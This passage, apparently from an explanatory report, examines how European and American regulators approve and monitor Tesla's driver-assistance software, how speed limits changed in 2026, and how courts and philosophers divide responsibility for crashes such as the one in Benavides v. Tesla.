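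Restricting FSD in fog is harder, because the software would first have to recognise the fog, an ability NHTSA is investigating. Tesla's publicity can also undermine any such limit. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believes that claim may keep the system on in fog and see little reason to watch the road more closely, even after an update has made the warnings louder.

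## Who checks a change before it reaches the road?

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of car or driver-assistance system. A national vehicle authority grants this approval after examining the design and documents and testing samples. Every car that matches the approved type can then go on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and for parts, which include driver-assistance systems, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

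Type approval works for a part like a headlamp, which stays the same after an authority approves it. A car's software may change a few weeks after approval, so the rules also have to specify which changes an authority checks before drivers get them.

### Three UN regulations

Most of these rules come from a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations. The EU applies them, but the United States does not.

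UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, explains that an authority checks both the manufacturer's system for managing updates and the vehicle itself. The manufacturer must keep records that show, whenever an authority asks, what software each type of vehicle is running and whether a given update affects an approval. The vehicle must, for example, return to the earlier version or enter a safe state if an installation fails. The user must also be told what an update changes.

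Regulation 156 introduced an identification number for approved software, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so software approved under Regulation 171 has an R171SWIN. According to the testing company UL, the manufacturer defines the number, which represents the software that matters for that approval. An inspector can compare the number in a car with the one in the approval documents. But the manufacturer only has to change the number when new software leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run different software.

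Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to look for ways an attacker could interfere with a car, including through a forged update, and to protect against them. One protection is the digital signature on an update. Manufacturers must also watch for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authority at least once a year. These measures do not test whether a genuine update from the manufacturer makes the car drive worse.

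Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which include most Level 2 systems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Electrek (2026) reported that manufacturers must take measures against over-reliance, including visual, audible and haptic signals. Manufacturers must also report safety-critical incidents and send the authority a performance report at least once a year.

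### Which updates need permission?

Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must check whether every update affects an approved function. The table applies this check to five examples.

| Update | Effect on the approval | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the map | None | The manufacturer records the update and informs the user |
| Retrained network with the same functions and limits | The manufacturer concludes that everything the approval covers stays the same | The manufacturer keeps its assessment, which the authority can inspect |
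| Lower speed cap | Changes an approved function | The manufacturer tells the authority, which decides whether the approval still holds |
| Hands-free motorway driving in a car that used to require hands on the wheel | Adds a function that the rules allow | The manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval, and the authority may want more tests |
| Hands-free driving in towns | Adds a function that the rules don't allow | The manufacturer needs an exemption, on which the other EU countries eventually vote |

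Updating cars that are already registered raises a further problem, because national law governs registration. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, listed this as an open point and wanted countries to harmonise their laws so that updates affecting an approval could reach registered cars. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), most cars in Finland need no new inspection when they receive Tesla's system, because the authority that approved the system has already assessed a car equipped with it.

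Checks are weakest when an update retrains a network. The manufacturer decides whether the update affects the car's approval, and it can make an honest mistake. In the earlier example, retraining a small network to ignore shadows also made it miss a tyre on the road. A company whose tests contained no tyres would classify that update as harmless, and no authority would examine it in advance. An audit of the company's procedures can show that it tests its software, but is much less likely to reveal that one obstacle is missing from the tests.

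### How Tesla's system got its Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026, the RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Drivers there may take their hands off the wheel in towns and on country roads as well as on motorways. Existing rules did not allow this, so the RDW used the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's regulation on vehicle approval.

Under Article 39, the manufacturer must show that technology departing from the rules is at least as safe as those rules require. The national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, and other EU countries may recognise it. Meanwhile, the member states vote, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise the approval for the whole EU.

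Traficom describes three departures from the rules. The driver doesn't have to be physically involved in the driving at all times, even away from motorways. The car may adapt its speed to other traffic if the software can't reliably determine the speed limit. The remaining exemptions exist because the rules treat functions such as lane keeping and speed control separately, whereas Tesla's end-to-end network works as a single system.

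Tesla was not the first to use this route. RDW notes that Ford has an Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise, and that BMW has one for hands-free motorway driving with automated lane changes. Hands-free driving is harder in towns because they have more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists.

The examination took more than 18 months. The RDW made over 1,000 test runs with its own equipment, and testing on tracks and public roads lasted more than 3,000 hours, some of them in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe with the system. It compared these cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have FSD (Supervised).

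That comparison has a weakness, because test drivers are probably more alert than customers and may drive on different roads. The previous section's crash rates show how much a different mix of roads can distort a result. The RDW says its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, and they may have corrected for these differences, but the RDW has not published the calculation.

The approval also depends heavily on the driver. Traficom describes the driver's active monitoring and intervention as the system's "primary means of risk management". Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who stays inattentive eventually loses the use of the system for a while.

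Traficom worried that in an emergency, a driver with free hands would first have to move them to the wheel, which the software might be turning at that moment, while also watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. Traficom also looked closely at overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where cameras can't see far ahead. Its overall view of the system was still positive, and Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

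The RDW continues to monitor the system. For now, Tesla must report every month instead of every year, and the RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. According to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026), the RDW said it had used European data, had checked how Tesla collected them and had not relied on the manufacturer alone. If so, flaws in Tesla's published figures may not have affected the decision, but outsiders can't confirm this without the data.

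### The changes of November 2026

On 3 November, the RDW approved several changes to the system. Until then, drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The new maximum is 10%, and the margin resets to zero each time the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other speed-related functions are now off by default. Tesla is sending the changes over the air to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer.

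The braking distances below assume hard braking at 7 metres per second squared and leave out the reaction time.

| Speed limit | Old cap | New cap | Braking distance from each cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h | 31 metres, now 17 |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h | 79 metres, now 43 |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h | 124 metres, now 67 |

The update also put the name Tesla Assisted Driving on the car's screen and in the manual. Tesla had already started using the new name on its European websites in October, after years of criticism of the old one, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026).

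The RDW decided that the changes needed no new approval. According to 凤凰网, it reasoned that they would not harm the way the system works or the car drives and would have no unexpected effects. The existing approval still applied under the same conditions, so the RDW did not change the approval documents. It informed nine other EU countries that had adopted its approval.

This is easy to defend for a lower speed cap, because drivers could already choose any speed the new cap allows. The argument would not work for an update that raised the cap from 10% back to 50%, and it is weaker for changes that affect how drivers behave. A driver used to a margin of 10% may now adjust the setting at the start of every trip, perhaps while moving. That risk is small compared with driving at 150 km/h in a 100 km/h zone, but it shows why an authority has to consider the driver even when an update only tightens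 a limit.

San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that the RDW approved further limits on 16 November, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. On a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit, a driver who uses any of the margin still allowed above the limit now has to hold the wheel. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the car also gives earlier attention warnings.

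Accounts differ over who wanted the changes. Martins (2026), in *Tesla reduz velocidade do FSD/TAD na Europa*, writes that the RDW demanded them, but Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla requested them. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) attributes them to pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Tesla most likely made the request because it needed those countries' votes. Germany had said it would support EU approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%.

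### The safety council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, has opposed the approval since April. Its main objections concern speeding, secret evidence and over-reliance.

In September, ETSC called on the Commission and member states in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) to reject two speed functions, one that lets the driver set a margin above the limit and one that adapts the car's speed to its surroundings. A car that exceeds the limit by a set percentage helps its driver break the law. Tesla had argued, according to Traficom's summary in June, that drivers need some flexibility if the software misreads a speed limit and the car would otherwise go too slowly. Tesla also said that a car driving exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic that doesn't keep to it.

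The first reason no longer fits the design very well. If the software reads a limit of 50 km/h where the real one is 80, the old margin let the driver raise the speed to 75, but the new one allows only 55, so the driver has to press the accelerator or take over. If it reads 80 in a 50 zone, the old margin allowed 120 km/h and the new one still allows 88. A margin of 10% is too small to correct most misread signs, so it now mainly lets the car keep up with drivers who are speeding. The reduction addresses much of ETSC's concern about extreme speeds, but not its objection to speeding by design.

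ETSC's second complaint is about evidence. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC put nine questions to the RDW. It asked for proof that the system makes roads safer than the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in new cars, and for details of how the car checks that the driver's hands are available. It also asked whether the RDW had tested the system in other countries and at night.

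The RDW replied in general terms that it receives commercially sensitive information from manufacturers and is as open as the law allows. Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold Tesla's software or internal documents, but not the number of collisions, the distance driven on each type of road, or the definition of a relevant incident, none of which would help a competitor build a similar system.

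The RDW's public claims about safety have also become more modest. In April, the RDW said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it called the system at least as safe as the others, which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Neither statement shows that drivers are safer with the system on than when they drive themselves with automatic emergency braking. The RDW does say that *correct* use contributes positively to road safety. That claim leaves out drivers who stop paying attention, as did Tesla's similar condition for its lane changes in 2019.

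ETSC also asked how the RDW had assessed over-reliance during days, weeks and months of use. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (ETSC, 2026) pointed out that in March the NTSB had found that over-reliance contributed to two fatal American crashes. The RDW answered that the driver is continuously monitored. But a camera measures where the driver looks, and in the month-long American studies people became more distracted or learned how long they could ignore a reminder. Tesla's newer monitoring is stricter than that used in those studies, so their results may not apply to it. A published study of Dutch drivers over several months would be better evidence than either side has offered.

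ETSC considers American investigations of red-light violations and poor visibility relevant to the European decision, but the RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. A fault in the American version may not exist in the European one, but the European cars also rely on cameras, so the RDW should be able to explain how it tested them in glare.

Europe also lacks a crash investigator like the NTSB, as ETSC (2026) noted in June. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether the RDW would analyse the monitoring data for other countries that adopted its approval. The RDW answered that it would contact the authorities in those countries if something happened there. One software fault could affect cars in a dozen countries, but it remains unclear who would lead a technical investigation and whether anyone would publish the results.

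### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". As in the earlier calculation for rare software faults, the distance driven without an incident gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ distance = 3 ÷ 24 million km = 1 per 8 million km

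If relevant incidents happened once per 8 million kilometres on average, one would expect three in 24 million kilometres, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Seeing none therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

The RDW did not define "relevant", so it is unclear how reassuring this is. Tesla had recently reported three collisions in 7 million kilometres of Dutch driving away from motorways, according to EVwire, a newsletter for electric-car enthusiasts. If those collisions happened in the same period and with the system on, the RDW's "relevant incidents" can't include every collision. Tesla's figures work out to one collision per 2.3 million kilometres, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 0.8 million to one per 11 million.

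If "relevant" means a fatal crash, 24 million kilometres is far too short. Suppose ordinary driving produces one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres (an invented but realistic figure). A system with the same rate would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without one. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 30% chance.

The distance also includes kilometres in which the driver corrected the software. A car that made a serious mistake every 1,000 kilometres could have a clean record if its drivers caught every mistake. To tell whether a clean record was due to the software or the drivers, one would need to know how often drivers intervened and why.

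The June figure also cannot settle whether drivers rely too heavily on the system. The 24 million kilometres were spread over 40,000 cars, an average of only 600 kilometres per car. That is two weeks of use for the driver in the earlier examples, who covered 300 kilometres a week. Some owners will have driven much more, but the average owner was still new to the system.

NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reports that by 1 December there had still been no relevant incidents that required the RDW to intervene. This may be stronger evidence because it covers nearly eight months. But the RDW gave no new figure for distance and none for how often drivers took over, so it isn't possible to calculate a lower limit on the rate. Incidents that required the RDW to intervene may also be a narrower category than relevant incidents.

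### The vote in Brussels

The EU-wide decision is still open. National representatives first discussed the system in May, at the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles in Brussels. The RDW's presentation slot was extended from 20 minutes to 60, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). Traficom expected a vote in October, but the committee's next meeting was postponed to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The agenda lists a possible vote for the first time.

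The Commission is preparing a draft decision, but according to Jakobi, it has also written that everyone involved still thinks technical changes are needed to remove safety concerns. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. A vote on 15 December is therefore possible but not certain.

Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and 11 other countries, including Italy, now allow the system. On 4 December, France's transport minister said that France would vote in favour, after earlier objections to speeding and driver monitoring. If all of these countries vote yes and Germany keeps its conditional promise, Tesla will have 14 states and need one more. But a country that recognised the Dutch approval doesn't have to support the system in Brussels, and Sweden has argued against any tolerance above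 the speed limit.

If the committee approves, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. If it rejects the proposal, the existing national approvals, including the Dutch one, lapse after six months. Drivers used to hands-free driving in towns would then have to give it up, although their cars hadn't changed.

The vote also matters to other manufacturers. Once the Commission authorises an exemption, Article 40 of the same EU law requires it to start adapting the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC argues that a committee meeting behind closed doors would in effect be making policy on hands-free driving in towns, and wants a public discussion first. It also supports a suggestion by Britain and Japan to pause work on extending Regulation 171. Waiting would allow time to gather evidence from European roads,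 but a long delay would keep a useful system from drivers if the evidence turned out well.

### China and the United States

Regulators have also delayed Tesla's plans in China. They cleared the system earlier in 2026, and it has been available there on a limited basis since then, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). Claims Journal reported that Tesla began sending the software to some cars there on 4 December. As in Europe, regulators cleared the system before a wide release.

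In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and need no permission to release new driving software. American drivers therefore get improvements and repairs sooner, but they are also the first to encounter any fault that the manufacturer's tests missed.

The difference is greatest for new functions. The RDW spent more than 18 months examining Tesla's system, whereas older American Teslas received three versions of FSD v14 Lite in about seven weeks. No authority could repeat such an examination for every version. If Tesla starts updating its European software as often, many later versions may reach drivers based on the company's own judgement that they do not affect the approval.

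## Who answers for a crash when control was shared?

Suppose the update in the overtaking example, which cut the required gap from six seconds to four, leads to a crash. The software applied the new rule correctly. The driver, who knew only last month's version, expected the car to wait and didn't check the mirror, despite having agreed to watch the road. The manufacturer had changed the rule and left the driver to find out from the release notes.

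A court can order someone to pay for the damage even if no one deserves blame. Philosophers have mostly asked about blame, and this crash shows where their answers differ.

### Who deserves the blame?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator with clear instructions. But a machine that learns gets part of its behaviour from experience, so neither its programmers nor its operator can predict everything it will do, and there may be nobody to blame when it causes harm.

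Whether the overtaking crash leaves such a gap in responsibility depends on how the manufacturer changed the rule. If an engineer changed a six to a four, somebody knew exactly what the car would now do. If the company retrained a network and the shorter overtaking gap was a side effect, nobody chose it, and Matthias's argument applies. That still doesn't excuse the company, because people can deserve blame for taking a careless risk even if they couldn't foresee the exact harm. Its engineers couldn't predict this side effect, but they knew that retraining can cause some, and they decided how long to test and how many cars to update at once.

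In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that an automated car acts in collaboration with people, not alone. In his view, the car acts in the limited sense that it pursues goals and responds to its surroundings, but people set those goals and supervise it, and the people in charge of the collaboration are responsible. To identify them, Nyholm asks who can start and stop the car, who can monitor it, who understands how it works and whose preferences it follows.

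Under Nyholm's approach, a Level 2 car has two supervisors who may share the blame for a crash. The driver is supposed to watch the car and can stop it. The manufacturer can replace the software and understands it as well as anyone does. The approach doesn't say how to divide the blame when the manufacturer changes the software without the driver's knowledge.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish discusses accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, although they had limited control over the automation. Elish compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operators absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

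After the overtaking crash, police would quickly learn that the driver hadn't looked in the mirror, but they would be much less likely to learn that six seconds had become four. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which drivers got a disproportionate share of the blame, even when the system's limits left them little chance to react. Sometimes the driver does deserve the blame, but deciding that requires a standard for how much control the driver really had.

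Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour.

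The overtaking car probably fails both conditions. The driver wants to pass the lorry without forcing anyone to brake, and a car that pulls out when another is five seconds away doesn't respond to that reason. For the tracing condition, the driver accepted responsibility but understands only last month's version. The engineers understand the new version better but may well think the driver is responsible for how it is used. On this view, the driver lost meaningful control when the car installed the update, perhaps weeks before the crash. The manufacturer could have prevented that by making sure the driver knew about the new rule, or by accepting responsibility until the driver knew.

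This makes meaningful human control the most useful of the four ideas for semi-autonomous cars, because it shows what to fix before anyone gets hurt. It is less useful after a crash, because injured people still need compensation even if nobody meets the tracing condition.

### What 103 Tesla users said

Suryana and colleagues checked the two conditions against drivers' experience. They reanalysed Nordhoff and De Winter's 103 Zoom interviews with Tesla users, which lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants answered a fixed list of questions at their own pace, which reduced the interviewer's influence. Among other things, they described situations in which they had felt unsafe and how their trust had changed over time.

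The researchers then compared the answers with criteria for each condition. For tracking, they assessed whether the system met drivers' expectations, particularly about safety. It fell short because of technical limits, bad weather and poor roads, and sometimes because drivers disliked a manoeuvre that was technically sound. For tracing, they assessed whether someone could clearly be held responsible. That depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and whether they were using Autopilot or FSD. The same person may therefore be suited to supervising one system but not the other.

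The participants were not typical drivers. Tesla had chosen the FSD testers partly by their safety scores and had warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so they were probably better prepared than most later customers. The interviews also record what people said about their driving rather than how they drove, and the questions weren't designed to measure meaningful human control, a limitation George and colleagues point out in such research.

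Replacing "reasons" with "expectations" creates another difficulty. A car that keeps up with speeding traffic may meet its driver's expectations, but a pedestrian has good reasons to want it to slow down. The study also covers only the drivers' side of tracing. To find out whether anyone at Tesla both understood the software and accepted responsibility for it, researchers would have to interview the company's engineers and managers.

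### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home, with Autopilot on. The cruise control went no faster than 45 mph (72 km/h) on such roads, but McGee overrode it with the accelerator, as the driver in the Katy crash had done, and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). The car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

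McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 62 mph and was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, but it needed about 55 metres to stop, even with hard braking. The car pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

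McGee told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds at that speed. He knew that driving safely was his job and that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs, but he had believed it would stop for a parked car.

Tesla's records showed that the driver supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months, it had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims' side, thought that Tesla's December 2023 recall, with its one-week suspensions, would probably have prevented the crash. But she conceded that he might have been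 distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that the car was defective because Autopilot worked on roads Tesla hadn't designed it for, no camera checked whether McGee was watching the road, and the car didn't brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

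In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. It said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that punishing companies for what reckless drivers do would discourage companies from adding safety features. The claim about 2019 cars is strongest for automatic braking, since even the victims' other expert, Alan Moore, did not conclude that the car's emergency brakes should have triggered. It is weaker for the other two alleged defects, because GM had been selling Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and a map of permitted roads since 2017. Liability can also encourage safety, since a company that pays nothing when its safeguards fail has less reason to improve them.

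Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The table shows the amounts at stake, each rounded separately.

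| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times the compensation | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Tesla's fallback request to the trial judge | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Tesla cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which it says a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and there has been no news of a ruling since.

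Even if the verdict stands, it may not help many drivers. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers. Marquette University Law School notes that in most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. If McGee had been injured, Tesla would have owed him nothing in those states, even if the jury had assigned it the same share of the blame. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

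Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the product was made. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the case, says this ensures that courts judge a 2019 product by 2019 standards. That makes sense for a brake disc, which isn't updated after sale, but a car built in 2019 may be running 2026 software when it crashes in 2026. The case leaves open which date a court should use.

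The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce after the sale. If an update changed a car's overtaking rule and made the car defective, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

### What the names and advertisements promised

Tesla gave its customers conflicting messages. The manual for McGee's car said automatic steering was for use on highways and limited-access roads with "a fully attentive driver". But before McGee bought the car, Tesla released a video saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Musk said he would be shocked if, by the following year, human intervention didn't make driving less safe.

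The record doesn't show that any of this caused the crash. There was no evidence that McGee had seen that video or heard Musk's statements, although he had probably watched other videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. NHTSA thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, but Cummings conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself, a small minority that can still be dangerous when a company sells millions of cars.

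California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge found the marketing misleading, and in December 2025 the department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless it made changes. Tesla complied and avoided the suspension in February 2026. It has also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe.

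California's case didn't require proof that an advertisement had caused a particular crash, but customers who want compensation face a harder task. Drivers who say Tesla misled them about its self-driving technology have asked the full Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, to let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

Marketing also affects how much blame a driver deserves. A driver who ignores a clear warning deserves more blame than one who heard the company's chief executive say that supervision would soon be unnecessary. Likewise, if a manufacturer promises smoother overtaking in an update's release notes but doesn't mention that the car will now move into shorter gaps in traffic, it gives the driver a reason to relax just when checking the mirror matters more.

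### When responsibility passes from the driver

At Level 2, the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, whatever the software does. In New Jersey, police ticketed a Tesla owner for careless driving after the car, reportedly on Autopilot, hit a van parked in a driveway. Police thought the software might have mistaken the driveway for a street, according to ABC7 New York's *Tesla in autopilot crashes into van parked in driveway*. Ticketing the driver doesn't prevent anyone from suing the manufacturer, as the Benavides case shows.

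Since 2017, German law has allowed the driver of a Level 3 car to turn away from the traffic while the system is driving. The driver must take over when the car issues a takeover request, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. If the car hits a stationary vehicle without having issued a request, the driver hasn't broken a duty by looking elsewhere. But German law still makes the car's owner liable to the victim, whoever was at fault, and the owner's insurer normally pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

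Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more clearly. It lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. An authorised company, which will often be the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives and must make sure it still meets the required standard after updates.

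| | Level 2 | Authorised car in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must watch the road? | The driver | Nobody in the car, until it asks the user to take over |
| Who answers for running a red light? | The driver | The authorised company, to the regulator |
| Who pays the victim first? | Usually the driver's insurer | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer |
| What happens after a handover? | The driver was responsible throughout | The user becomes responsible after a set transition period |

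In 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The scheme won't help the driver in the overtaking example, because a car that needs constant supervision doesn't qualify. But the Act does address the confusion such cars can cause, by making it an offence to market a car that lacks authorisation in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

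An older British law, from 2018, allows insurers to refuse to cover a self-driving car owner's own injuries if the owner fails to install an update that they know, or should know, is critical to safety. That is reasonable when the update repairs a fault, but in the overtaking example the update introduced the danger, and an owner can't test a new version before accepting it.

### Which manufacturers have promised to pay

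A manufacturer can also accept liability voluntarily. Volvo said in 2015 that it would do so whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes made a similar promise for its Level 3 system, provided the driver had met their duties, such as responding to a request to take over. Both promises covered systems that didn't need constant supervision. Mercedes has given up Level 3 for now.

In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage caused by its automated parking in China, so that owners wouldn't have to claim on their own insurance. Parking damage is relatively cheap to cover because cars move slowly and most accidents injure no one. The manufacturer can also easily tell whether the software was on. Some other Chinese carmakers, including Xpeng, have offered extra cover, up to a fixed sum, for crashes that happen with driver assistance on.

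Extra cover gets money to owners sooner, but it isn't an admission that the manufacturer was responsible. For Level 2 driving in general, manufacturers still say the driver is responsible. On those terms, a company can keep adding functions to its software without taking on more of the legal risk. A bill in Florida's state senate would have gone further in the manufacturers' favour by limiting their liability for advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, but a senator can introduce it again.

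### Who holds the evidence

To divide responsibility, a court needs to know what the driver did, what the software did and which version was running. In a modern car, much of this information goes to the manufacturer, which may also be the defendant.

After the 2019 crash, McGee's car packed its sensor and Autopilot data into a file and sent it to Tesla. The victims' lawyers asked for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla said it couldn't find the file. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole file and discovered that Tesla had had it since the crash, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

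The victims accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Judge Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and ordered Tesla to pay the related legal and expert costs. Without the car's computers, the victims might never have learned that the data existed. Few people injured in a crash can afford experts to recover such data.

A Florida state judge was harsher in a separate case over another fatal crash. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing. When Tesla finally produced them, their form made them "virtually useless" to the plaintiffs. Tesla had said that it couldn't find any reports of incidents during testing, which the judge called "not credible", according to Electrek.

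People who haven't sued see even less. For example, they see a redacted version of Tesla's report on the fatal median crossing, a New Jersey crash that Electrek covered in October 2026. In another fatal New Jersey crash, in July 2025, a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda. No local report mentioned driver assistance, and Electrek had to match the crash to Tesla's federal data to learn that it was engaged.

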